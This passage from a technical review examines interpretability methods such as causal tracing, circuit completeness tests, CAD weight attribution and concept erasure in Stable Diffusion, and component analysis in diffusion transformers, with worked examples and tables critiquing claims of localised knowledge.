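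MLPs were also hard to judge one at a time. The model could still do the task after the removal of any single MLP except the first, but it failed when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed.

To test whether their account was complete, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences. The remaining heads still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without backup or suppressing heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 compared to 0.46. Reproducing the model's output is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything that contributes to that output. Leaving out heads that have opposing effects may even improve the match.

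They proposed a stricter test. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $F$ the average logit difference, then for any set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage to both. Randomly chosen sets passed this test. When the researchers searched for sets that would fail it, they found some with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even 26 carefully studied heads left out a good deal of what the rest of the network can do.

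### Layers that respond to one another

The sum $S = 4AB + 3C - 2D$ assumes that removing one part leaves the others unchanged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that this assumption fails in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter one from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was how much the layer's own output raised the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

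If later layers only built on earlier ones, removing a layer should cost at least as much as the layer itself contributes. For most layers and prompts, it cost less. The researchers found two reasons:

- **Compensation by attention.** When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. In their examples, layer 20 did this after they removed an earlier layer such as layer 18.
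- **Weaker suppression by MLPs.** Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer. When attention raised that logit less, the MLPs lowered it less.

Together, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Removing a layer that adds 10 to the answer's logit might therefore lower the logit by only 3, making the layer's contribution seem smaller than it is.

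Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model shows compensation even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

McGrath and colleagues also give a small model of why a removal that changes nothing is hard to interpret. The output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and the component $x$ normally equals $u$. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in two different cases. If $f = -x$, the output is always zero and the component never affects it. If $f$ is zero while $x$ is working but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, the output is always $u$, and the component supplies all of it in a normal run.

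Responses like these probably distort causal traces as well. If restoring a layer raises the probability of the right answer and late MLPs then lower it, the layer's indirect effect will understate what it contributed. McGrath and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the late MLPs behaved in their experiment.

In newer models, layers also counteract one another during ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the hidden state on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these additions tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added.

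To test whether the next layer was responding to the first layer's addition, the researchers scaled that addition up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing addition, especially early in the network, which resembles the compensation found in Chinchilla. The next layer also almost completely reversed some of the directions that the first layer used most, while reinforcing others.

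Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer cancels the unsuitable ones, but they say they did not test this idea. They present their findings as a challenge to the usual account of factual recall, in which successive layers gradually add information about a subject. Their evidence against this account is indirect, because they took their measurements on general text and did not check whether the cancelled content includes facts.

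The pattern was not found in GPT-2, so it gives no reason to doubt the original traces of GPT-2 XL. But it is a reason to be cautious about extending those results to Llama or Qwen models, where the next layer may remove part of what a restored layer puts back.

### How far the criticism holds

A defender of causal tracing could reply that Meng and colleagues did examine the other layers. They measured MLPs and attention separately, and they froze the later MLPs to see what those layers added to a restored state. The criticism is therefore too broad as a description of their paper.

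The freezing experiment answers only a small part of this question, because it couldn't separate the MLPs' contributions and was a poor test of attention. Choe and colleagues likewise argue that the 2022 procedure doesn't suppress attention enough to measure its contribution. They confirmed the role of early attention by blocking each module's output instead.

Another reply is that researchers can extend tracing from single components to the connections between them. Wang and colleagues did this with path patching, which changes what one component sends directly to another without changing its other connections. They say it generalises the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues brought to language models.

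Path patching can distinguish cases that look identical in an ordinary trace. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component may affect the output only through a second one, or it may affect the output directly while the second one amplifies or cancels its signal. The gap that Nguyen and colleagues point to therefore comes from restoring one component at a time and letting the rest of the network run. Copying activations between runs can help fill that gap if researchers control more of the network.

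For language models, the criticism is correct about a standard trace, but it was already out of date as a description of the field. By December 2024, researchers had shown what attention adds to factual recall, identified attention heads that make the right answer less likely, and measured how layers compensate for one another. These findings are not a full account, since even the circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" failed its strictest test.

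The criticism has more force for diffusion models. When Basu and colleagues traced Stable Diffusion's UNet, they neither froze the later layers nor put corrupted activations into an intact run to see which layers were needed to produce the picture. In February 2025, Lin, Basu and colleagues conceded much of the point in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. Several of them had worked on tracing image generators. They wrote that finding individual causal components doesn't automatically reveal the circuit, the set of connected components that performs a task, and described extracting circuits from multimodal models, a category in which they include image generators, as "still an open problem".

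Some later experiments on diffusion models test the other layers, but mostly within cross-attention. LocoGen withholds a painter's name from a few cross-attention layers, which is a kind of removal test. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues went further with music generators, showing that the unselected cross-attention layers had little effect even when steered together. Neither method tests the layers outside cross-attention.

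Basu and colleagues describe the first self-attention layer as storing style because restoring it usually brought the style back. Restoring it could have the same effect if the layer were redundant, or if it were only one of several layers that produce the style in sequence. The reverse experiment would help distinguish these cases. It would generate "an apple in the style of Van Gogh" from the intact prompt, but replace that one layer's activations at every step with those from the corrupted run. If the swirls disappeared, the picture would depend on the layer, although the weights that produce the swirls could still be elsewhere. If they stayed, the rest of the UNet could produce Van Gogh's style without that layer's clean activations.

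## Scoring every parameter for its contribution to a concept

After criticizing causal tracing, Nguyen and colleagues propose their own method, Component Attribution for Diffusion Model (CAD), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. CAD scores each weight instead of restoring activations. The score estimates how setting that weight to zero would affect a concept, such as a parachute. Removing a positive component should make the parachute less likely to appear, and removing a negative one should make it more likely.

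### Learning the scores from random removals

The idea comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, who studied image classifiers and language models. They treat a model as a set of $N$ components, which can be layers, attention heads, filters (small groups of weights that respond to a pattern in an image) or single weights. To remove a component, they set its weights to zero. If $m_i$ is 1 when component $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, they predict the model's output as a plain sum:

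$$f(m) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i m_i$$

The score $\alpha_i$ is what component $i$ contributes, and the formula assumes that this amount stays the same whichever other components are missing.

Their method, COAR, learns the scores by regression. It removes a random 5% or 10% of the components, runs the model on one example and records the output. After many repetitions, it fits the scores $\alpha_i$ to the results. This took 100,000 runs for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, and 200,000 for a vision transformer with 82,944 components.

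Shah and colleagues then predicted the effect of new random removals. In ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters removed, the predictions correlated with the real outputs at 0.65. In GPT-2, tested on short stories, the average correlation was between 0.83 and 0.89. Adding up separate contributions can therefore approximate a network's output fairly well even when its parts interact, which the researchers say they had no reason to expect.

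### Replacing the regression with a gradient

This approach takes too much computation to use on the weights of an image generator. If each of 100,000 measurements needed a finished picture, and each picture took 28 steps, the network would have to run 2.8 million times for one concept. Even 100,000 measurements would be too few, because the regression has to estimate a score for each of Stable Diffusion's hundreds of millions of weights.

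Nguyen and colleagues keep the sum but estimate the scores with calculus. Let $J(c, w)$ measure how well a model with weights $w$ generates concept $c$, and let $\tilde{w}$ be the same weights after some of them, the set $S$, become zero. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$J(c, \tilde{w}) \approx J(c, w) + \sum_{i} (\tilde{w}_i - w_i) \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Weights outside $S$ don't change, so their terms vanish. Inside $S$, $\tilde{w}_i$ is zero, so each difference is $-w_i$. Rearranging gives the loss caused by the removal:

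$$J(c, w) - J(c, \tilde{w}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

According to the linear model, the same loss is the sum of the $\alpha_i$ in $S$. Matching the two sums term by term gives

$$\alpha_i \approx w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

A weight's score is its value times the gradient of $J$. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the weights. In practice the program averages over several pictures and noise levels, but an edit takes only about 66 seconds.

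*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts methods for scoring components into those that perturb the model, those that use gradients and those that fit a linear approximation. CAD makes the same assumption as the linear methods but calculates its scores from gradients. The drawback is that these scores differ from those a regression would give.

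Shah and colleagues had already tested the gradient formula as one of the baselines for COAR. They called it "gradient-times-parameter", and it is the same as CAD's score except for the sign. In the ResNet-50 test, COAR reached 0.65. The best baseline, which removes one filter at a time and measures the effect, reached 0.34, so the gradient formula did no better than that.

CAD's scores may be more accurate than this, because a first-order estimate is more accurate for smaller changes. Shah and colleagues removed 5% of all filters, whereas CAD removes a much smaller share of individual weights. But their result does show that the effects of filters don't simply add up, since removing one filter at a time involves no approximation and the separate effects still predicted joint removals badly.

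### The scores in the four-part example

The earlier example of a network with four parts shows the same problem in miniature. Its score was

$$S = 4AB + 3C - 2D$$

with every part equal to 1 in the intact network, for a total of 5. Multiplying each part by its gradient gives:

| Part | Gradient | Value times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4B = 4$ | 4 |
| B | $4A = 4$ | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | −2 | −2 |

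CAD improves on a causal trace, which gave A and B no credit, because it would find both of them. It would also find that D works against the output. But like the earlier single removals, the scores count the 4 points from A and B twice, so they sum to 9 when the whole is 5. A researcher who removed both would expect a loss of 8 based on the scores, but the real loss would be 4.

CAD is in effect a removal test that uses a gradient instead of thousands of separate runs, so it also misses redundant parts. For the earlier redundant pair, E and F, the score can be written as

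$$S = 5(E + F - EF)$$

At $E = F = 1$, the gradient for E is $5(1 - F) = 0$, and the gradient for F is also 0. Both parts therefore get a score of zero, although together they supply everything. CAD could completely miss a concept that the network holds in duplicate.

In the first example, if the researchers removed each part with a probability of 50%, regression would give A, B, C and D best-fitting scores of 2, 2, 3 and −2, which do sum to 5. With a probability of 5%, the scores would be 3.8, 3.8, 3 and −2, almost the same as the gradient scores. So even a perfect regression gives no single right score for A, because the score depends on the removal probability. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that COAR's scores predicted best when the test removed about the same share of components as the training runs had.

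### What the score measures for a concept

To erase an object, Nguyen and colleagues define $J$ as the distance between two estimates of the noise:

$$J(c, w) = \mathbb{E} \left\| \text{sg}\left[\epsilon_w(z_t, c_b, t)\right] - \epsilon_w(z_t, c, t) \right\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_w(z_t, c, t)$ is the network's estimate with the prompt "parachute", and $\epsilon_w(z_t, c_b, t)$ is its estimate with a base prompt, such as an empty one. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between them. If $J$ were zero, the word "parachute" would have no effect.

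CAD-Erase uses this score as follows.

1. The model generates pictures of the concept.
2. The program adds noise to them, compares the two estimates and computes the gradient of $J$.
3. It multiplies each weight by its gradient.
4. In each row of each linear layer it treats, it sets the weights with the highest scores to zero.

A high score means that a weight helps the prompt influence the picture. The weight may contain something about what parachutes look like, or it may only help pass the word "parachute" through the model. Nguyen and colleagues treat positive components as "knowledge storage", which is more than the score can support.

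The "sg" in the formula stands for "stop gradient" and holds the unprompted estimate fixed. But the same weights produce both estimates, so removing a weight changes both. The score therefore estimates how far the prompted picture moves towards the original model's unprompted picture, which the edited model no longer produces exactly.

CAD-Erase also ranks weights by their scores for the target concept alone, so a weight that makes the network respond more strongly to any prompt would score high for parachutes, churches and golf balls alike. When Shah and colleagues use COAR to edit a classifier, they correct for this by comparing each component's scores on the target examples with its scores on unrelated ones and removing the components with the clearest difference. Removing eight of ResNet-50's filters this way reduced its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall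 accuracy intact.

To check the estimate, Nguyen and colleagues removed random sets of weights 1,000 times and plotted the predicted values of $J$ against the real ones. They don't give a correlation in the text. Random sets are also an easier test than the sets CAD-Erase removes. They contain both positive and negative components, whose effects partly cancel, so $J$ doesn't change much. CAD-Erase removes only weights that push $J$ in the same direction, and a first-order estimate becomes less reliable as the total change grows. The scores of the removed weights could even sum to more than $J$, which would make the predicted value negative, although a squared distance can't fall below zero.

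### Erasing objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main test uses ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and a fish called the tench. Nguyen and colleagues erased one object at a time, generated pictures of all ten, and had ResNet-50 classify them. They removed 0.1% of the components and tried four types of module in turn:

| Where the program removed weights | Accuracy on the erased object (%) | Accuracy on the other nine (%) |
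|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unedited model) | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.82 | 71.19 |
| Self-attention layers | 5.28 | 58.02 |
| Cross-attention layers | 25.40 | 42.33 |
| Residual layers | 18.96 | 20.87 |

Editing the feed-forward layers makes the erased object almost disappear, while the other objects lose about 7 percentage points on average. This loss ranges from about 3 points after erasing golf balls to almost 14 after erasing garbage trucks. Editing the residual layers damages the erased object and the others about equally.

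Nguyen and colleagues infer that weights outside the feed-forward layers are "highly entangled", meaning that they serve many concepts at once. This is plausible, but setting a weight to zero is a crude intervention, and a gentler one can be specific in cross-attention too. Two of the methods they compare with CAD, UCE and RECE, rewrite cross-attention weights so that the name of the object leads to something else. Averaging the reported figures over the ten objects gives:

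| Method | What it does | Erased object (%) | Other nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Erase | Removes weights | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| ConceptPrune | Removes weights | 13.3 | 66.0 |
| ESD | Retrains the UNet | 0.7 | 51.2 |
| UCE | Rewrites cross-attention | 3.3 | 78.9 |
| RECE | Rewrites cross-attention further | 0.1 | 77.8 |

CAD-Erase is clearly better than ConceptPrune, the other method that removes weights. But RECE erases the objects more thoroughly and does less damage to the rest, without changing any feed-forward weights. If a successful erasure showed where the model stores the concept of a parachute, the concept would have to be stored both in the weights CAD-Erase removes and in the weights RECE changes. Nguyen and colleagues cite the finding by Hase and colleagues that edits also work well outside the layers that tracing identifies, yet their own case for storage depends on edits too.

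Styles gave a more mixed result. The researchers tested five painters' styles and measured how different pictures looked after each edit, using an automatic metric called LPIPS. Erasing Van Gogh's style changed pictures in that style by 0.198 and pictures in the other four styles by 0.089. Erasing Rembrandt's or Caravaggio's style also affected the other's, which makes sense given how similar their paintings are. LPIPS measures only how different the pictures look, so these scores don't show whether a style is gone.

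The method also worked in other versions of Stable Diffusion. In version 2.1, the erased object was still recognisable in about 6% of pictures on average, and accuracy on other objects stayed near 79%. Churches were an exception, at 38%. CAD-Erase also greatly reduced explicit images in versions 1.4 and XL, but reduced them less in 2.1 and in 3.5, which is a diffusion transformer.

### Whether an erased concept is gone

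Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the edited models with two methods that search for a prompt that brings the erased object back. After CAD-Erase had removed churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacks succeeded in 40% and 48% of cases, and for parachutes in 46% and 56%. Several other erasing methods did worse, and the researchers take the comparison as further support for the claim that a small number of components store the knowledge. The results more naturally suggest that much of the knowledge was still there. If the removed weights had been the only ones storing the model's knowledge of churches, no prompt should have been able to bring one back.

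*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes erasures that destroy the model's ability to draw a concept from those that leave the ability in place but guide the model away from using it. Removing weights can be the second kind of erasure. For example, removing the weights that pass on the word "church" would make the model avoid churches without destroying its ability to draw them.

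A similar dispute has developed over memorised pictures, which are training images that a model reproduces almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traces them to individual neurons and reports that removing those neurons prevents the copying without harming other pictures. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) concludes that memorisation is confined to a compact part of the model. The paper used different sets of memorised prompts to find the weights to remove, and the resulting models were about equally good at avoiding the copies. They also drew similar pictures from the same starting noise, which suggested that the removed weights overlapped.

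*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes the idea that a memorised picture is stored in one location. Removing weights did not eliminate the memorised pictures, at least not without lowering the general quality of the model's images. The encoded prompts that trigger a given picture are widely spread, and two of them can produce it through quite different activations. Different methods also select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture, though they should largely agree if it had one location.

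The result concerns a single memorised image and may not carry over to a general concept such as a parachute. But it suggests testing CAD by comparing its positive components for "parachute" with those that another method finds.

### Negative components

To find components that suppress a concept, Nguyen and colleagues use a different objective, which they compute from real pictures. For each object, they took five photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. CAD-Amplify then sets the weights with the most negative scores to zero. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures before and after:

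| Object | Version of Stable Diffusion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 1.4 | 7.2 | 27.6 |
| Chain saw | 1.4 | 69.0 | 98.2 |
| Church | 1.4 | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| Gas pump | 1.4 | 79.0 | 94.6 |
| Tench | 1.4 | 80.4 | 93.4 |
| Cassette player | 2.1 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| Parachute | 2.1 | 63.2 | 96.4 |

Surprisingly, deleting weights without retraining can make a model much better at drawing a chain saw. The effect doesn't always carry over between versions, as the cassette player gained only 3 points in version 2.1.

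The role of the negative components in an intact model is less clear. They might hold back the concept, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, or produce something else, such as a busy background, that makes the object harder to recognise. The example pictures fit either explanation, since the edited model adds details that make the object more recognisable. ResNet-50 both selected the example photographs and judged the results, so some of the gain could come from pictures that are more typical by its standard. The results for amplified objects don't include accuracy on the other classes, so we can't tell whether the edit strengthened chain saws in particular or simple, centred objects in general.

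The researchers also tried increasing the negative components instead of removing them. By the first-order formula, doubling a weight should change $J$ by as much as removing it, but in the opposite direction, so doubling the negative components should suppress the object:

| Negative components multiplied by | Erased object (%) | Other nine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78.26 | 78.26 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 70.64 |
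| 3 | 0.16 | 35.79 |

Doubling the negative components erased the objects almost as well as removing the positive components did. This confirms that the negative components matter, but it weakens the case that the positive components store the knowledge, because the object disappears even with all of them intact. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge may remain in the positive components after such an edit. The same caution should apply to removing the positive components, which may also leave knowledge elsewhere in the model.

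The formula also predicts that multiplying by 1.5 will have half the effect of doubling, but it had no effect. This doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is wrong, because the formula predicts $J$, and a classifier can keep recognising a parachute until the picture has changed a good deal.

Nguyen and colleagues say they were the first to show that negative components exist. That can be true only of diffusion models, because Wang and colleagues had already found attention heads in GPT-2 that make the right answer less likely. Shah and colleagues had also used negative scores in classifiers. Removing 26 of 22,720 filters from a model that identifies blond hair in celebrity photographs raised accuracy on the group it handled worst from 47% to 85%.

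### Few weights in many layers

Basu and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that knowledge in the UNet is distributed. Nguyen and colleagues present their "localization hypothesis", that a small number of parameters hold the knowledge, as an alternative, but the two conclusions are compatible.

CAD-Erase removes weights from every row of every linear layer it treats. At a rate of 0.1%, it removes one weight from a row of 1,000. The edit changes a small share of the network's weights but reaches every feed-forward layer from the down blocks to the up blocks. The removed weights are spread across these layers because the procedure takes some from every row, whatever the scores are.

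| | Basu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | Layers | Single weights |
| What they do | Restore a layer's activations in a damaged run | Set weights to zero in an intact model |
| What they find | Many different layers can each bring an attribute back | Removing a small share of weights makes an object disappear |
| What they call it | Distributed | Localized |

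A style could easily fit both descriptions, with a few important weights in each of many layers. To test whether a concept is local to a layer, one would remove the highest-scoring weights from one feed-forward layer at a time, or rank all the weights together and see which layers the top 0.1% come from. The row-by-row rule prevents this comparison between layers because it removes the highest-scoring weights even in an unimportant row and keeps the next-highest in an important one.

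The removals also don't fully justify the word "localized". If the network produces a concept through a chain of steps, a small edit can disable the concept even though most of the network helps produce it.

### How complete the view is

Nguyen and colleagues say that analysing both positive and negative components gives a "complete view" of diffusion models. Their method gives each weight a signed score, including weights in layers that causal tracing would have excluded, but it still leaves several gaps.

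The positive and negative components come from separate rankings. CAD-Erase selects weights that widen the gap between the prompted and unprompted estimates, while CAD-Amplify uses real photographs. Changing the objective makes sense because widening that gap further wouldn't necessarily produce a better image of a parachute. But with different objectives, subtracting the negative total from the positive one isn't meaningful, and the same weight could in principle appear in both rankings.

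The researchers also say that they didn't study layers or modules as components, denoising stages, or locations in the image. They criticized causal tracing for not showing how the other layers contribute, but CAD doesn't measure that either. Adding up the scores within each layer wouldn't be a safe way to measure it. If each layer multiplies the output of the one before, every layer's scores add up to the whole output, so three layers would together appear to contribute 300% of it.

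Like other removal tests, CAD depends on what replaces the missing part. Shah and colleagues warn that setting weights to zero gives the remaining parts unusual activations. *FlyHack* (2026) studies a network based on the wiring of a fly's visual system and compares first-order scores with the measured effect of changing each connection individually. When the change replaced a connection's normal signal with the signal from a contrasting input, scores calculated for that replacement ranked the connections well, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 in two models. Scores calculated for zeroing the connections did badly on the same test, at 0.28 and −0.03. A first-order score can therefore be quite accurate, but only for the intervention it was designed to predict. CAD's scores may be of little use for predicting what would happen if, for example, the weights for Van Gogh's style were replaced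 with more neutral ones.

Newer work on language models tries to avoid adding up separate effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ interacting components would need $2^n$ runs, one for each combination. That would be 65,536 runs for the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and about $10^{21}$ for all 70 layers of its UNet.

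Their method instead learns to rank components by importance. At each training step, the program picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components alone and replaces the rest with their values from a different input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. Each component's rank therefore reflects how useful it is alongside others, in both small and large groups. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, and the next best scored 1.95. Arora and colleagues also applied it to individual weights, and found that undoing a small share of the changes made by fine-tuning a language model could reverse a behaviour that the fine-tuning had introduced.

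Unlike CAD, this method tests groups of components directly, but a ranking still can't capture everything about how parts combine. In the four-part example, the best single part to keep is C, which gives 3 points by itself, while the best pair is A and B, which gives 4. No ranking can put C first and also put A and B in the first two places.

In image generation, "concept attribution" also has a second meaning. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tracing a style or an object in a picture back to the training images from which the model learned it. That may be more useful to an artist concerned about copyright, but it doesn't identify the weights that produce Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him.

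## What attention heads, denoising steps and text-encoder layers contribute to an image

CAD gives each weight one score averaged over noise levels, so it can't show when a part of an image generator matters or which other parts it works with. Other studies have examined the layers of the text encoder, the attention heads and MLPs of the denoising network, and the denoising steps at which these act. A few have also traced how one part feeds into another.

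### Drawing pictures from unfinished prompts

Causal tracing singled out the first layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied what the later layers add. They stop the encoder partway and let the rest of the generator draw from what it has produced so far. If $h^{(l)}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens after block $l$, the picture is

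$$I_l = \text{Diff}\left(\text{ln}_f(h^{(l)})\right)$$

where $\text{ln}_f$ is the encoder's final normalisation and $\text{Diff}$ is the rest of the generator. The method needs no training. In effect it removes all the later blocks at once, so a comparison of pictures from two depths shows what the blocks in between added.

They applied it to DeepFloyd's T5 encoder and Stable Diffusion 2.1's CLIP encoder. They drew pictures from every fourth layer, and human annotators and GPT-4V checked whether each object appeared and had the right colour. In DeepFloyd, longer descriptions needed more layers:

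| Prompt | Layers at which the right picture emerged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4 to 16 | "A cow", by layer 8 |
| One object with a colour | 16 to 20 | "A yellow dolphin", at layer 16 |
| Two objects with colours | 20 to 24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", at layer 24 |

The main results include only prompts for which the full model produced a correct image, so the success rate has to reach 100% at the last layer. The useful information is how late in the layers the rate rises.

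The concepts in a prompt often appear in the image before the right relation between them does. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues call the early states a "bag of concepts".

The two encoders differed in which noun appeared at an earlier layer. In T5, it was the noun higher in the grammatical structure in about half of the prompts, whichever noun came first in the sentence. In CLIP, it was usually the first noun in the sentence, whatever its grammatical role. The researchers suggest that the training objective may explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that only T5 lets tokens use information from later tokens.

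Familiar animals, such as the kangaroo, emerged as early as layer 8, but unfamiliar ones mostly appeared only in the top layers. For an unfamiliar species, images from T5's successive layers showed first some animal, then one of the right broad kind, and finally the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal. Celebrities' faces became recognisable only in the last layers.

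Toker and colleagues contrast this gradual retrieval with the view that facts are local to specific layers. Meng and colleagues also thought that several MLPs build up a fact together, so the two views differ less than that contrast suggests. Even if the species appears only in images made from later layers, earlier layers might already encode it in a form that the denoising network can't use, because the network learned to use the text encoder's final output.

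Even so, the experiment helps explain why the text encoder has a single causal state. Producing the right image requires later layers as well as the first, which fits the idea that restoring the first layer repairs the painter's name and the remaining layers then process it. If the first layer supplied everything the UNet needed, an image generated from an early layer's state should already be right.

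Later text-encoder layers can also make the image worse. About 80% of the failed prompts about one coloured object or a relation between two objects had produced a correct image at an earlier layer. Some of those successes may be luck, since each prompt had several earlier layers at which to succeed. Failed prompts about unfamiliar animals or famous people had rarely succeeded at an earlier layer, which suggests that the encoder often lacked the knowledge altogether.

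*Diffusion Lens* shows the combined result of a stretch of layers. It doesn't rank the layers or separate attention from MLPs, and *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that it doesn't visualise the direct contributions of these smaller parts.

### What the activations contain at each step

The denoising network runs repeatedly to produce an image, so it has steps as well as layers. Yamamoto and colleagues studied both its components and its steps in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks. Their activation reader is a version of the language model Llama 3.1. A small network compresses the 1,024 image tokens of one block into 64 vectors, and the language model receives these with a question about the finished picture. The team trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, using about 2.5 million questions and answers.

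Some questions concern things the prompt specifies. Others concern details that the generator chose by itself, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt is only "capital letter a". Accuracy on the first kind stayed about the same from step to step. Accuracy on the second kind rose, and how much it rose depended on the property:

| Change from step 6 to step 21 | Properties the prompt left open |
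|---|---|
| Small | Placement of objects, lighting, presence of an object, viewpoint |
| Large | Colour, setting and background, clothing and hair, exact identity of objects |

The number of objects became easier to read mainly between steps 13 and 21, and colour and material mainly between steps 6 and 13. Plausibly, the generator settles the layout first and the details later. High accuracy at an early step is good evidence that the activations already contain a property, but low accuracy is ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, because the reader might fail to extract information that is there.

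### Ranking and swapping components

Yamamoto and colleagues used attribution patching to find the components behind an attribute, such as door colour. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect each swap would have.

1. The generator draws two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ only in "red door" and "blue door".
2. The activation reader answers a question about the door. The score $M$ is the log-probability it gives to the answer for the first picture minus that for the second.
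3. The program computes how $M$ changes with each component's output, and averages this gradient over a series of inputs between those of the two pictures.
4. It multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs.

With $w_c$ for the output of component $c$, $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the two inputs and $\bar{g}_c$ for the average gradient, the score is

$$\text{score}_c = \left\langle w_c(u_a) - w_c(u_b),\; \bar{g}_c \right\rangle$$

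CAD's score is similar, but here the replacement is an output that the network produces for another prompt, not zero.

They scored 1,375 components in the first 21 blocks, including MLPs and attention heads, and counted what a head takes from text tokens separately from what it takes from image tokens. To test the ranking from step 6, they generated one picture while replacing the top components' outputs with those from the other picture at all 28 steps. A swap succeeded if a language model judged that the result showed the other picture's attribute. For comparison, they ranked components with a vision-language model that received the picture decoded at step 6.

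| Components swapped | Chosen at random (%) | Ranked with the vision-language model (%) | Ranked with the activation reader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 56.2 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 58.8 | 81.2 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 86.3 |

These are averages over five attributes, with 16 pairs of pictures each. The advantage over random components is large. The advantage over the vision-language model came mainly from artistic style and whether the subject looked wet. The two rankings did about equally well on the main subject and the colour of a door.

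The swaps have the same weakness as the UNet traces, because each replacement output can contain information about the other unfinished picture. The MLP in the first block, which ranked high for every attribute, processes the unfinished picture almost directly. Copying its output 28 times may transfer much of the other picture, whether or not the MLP has anything to do with style. The random components were of the same types as the chosen ones, so copying any MLP wasn't enough, but copying the earliest one could still have a special effect.

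Another experiment, by Yamamoto and colleagues, avoids the problem because it copies nothing. They trained small additions to the weights of only eight components to push the generator towards an attribute, such as an oil-painting style. The attribute appeared in 34% of pictures when they used the eight components ranked highest for it, in 17% when they used the top eight for a different attribute, and in 8% when they used random components. This is better evidence that some components matter for a particular attribute, although the attribute was still missing from about two-thirds of the pictures.

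MLPs in the earliest blocks scored high for every attribute, while the other leading components varied by attribute. Block 14 had the largest share of the positive scores for door colour at all three steps. For style and saturation, the first block overtook it by step 21. These two blocks had a smaller share of the scores for the main subject and for wetness.

The ranking also changed during denoising. The share of the score from attention heads' use of text tokens fell, while the share from the top four components rose. The researchers suggest that the network relies less on the prompt as the picture takes shape. The method may also contribute, because the two unfinished pictures differ more at later steps, so the first components to process them have larger differences to pass on. The swap test used only the ranking from step 6, so it doesn't confirm the later rankings.

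This work mostly ranks components. The swaps show that 32 of them can together change an attribute, but not which of them depend on others. The swaps also exclude the text tokens, which may matter. Yamamoto and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues, which found that the text tokens of a diffusion transformer pick up a good deal of information about the final picture even at early steps.

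### How local a memorised picture is

A memorised training image is a useful test of locality, because there is one right output to check for. In 2024, *Finding NeMo* examined 500 captions for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces all or part of a training image. It looks for the responsible neurons in the cross-attention layers of the down and mid blocks, specifically in the outputs of the value matrices:

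1. The program finds neurons that are unusually active for the caption and sets them to zero, adding more until the sign of memorisation disappears. The sign is that the first denoising step looks much the same from different starting noise.
2. It turns the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then singly, and drops any whose return doesn't bring the sign back.

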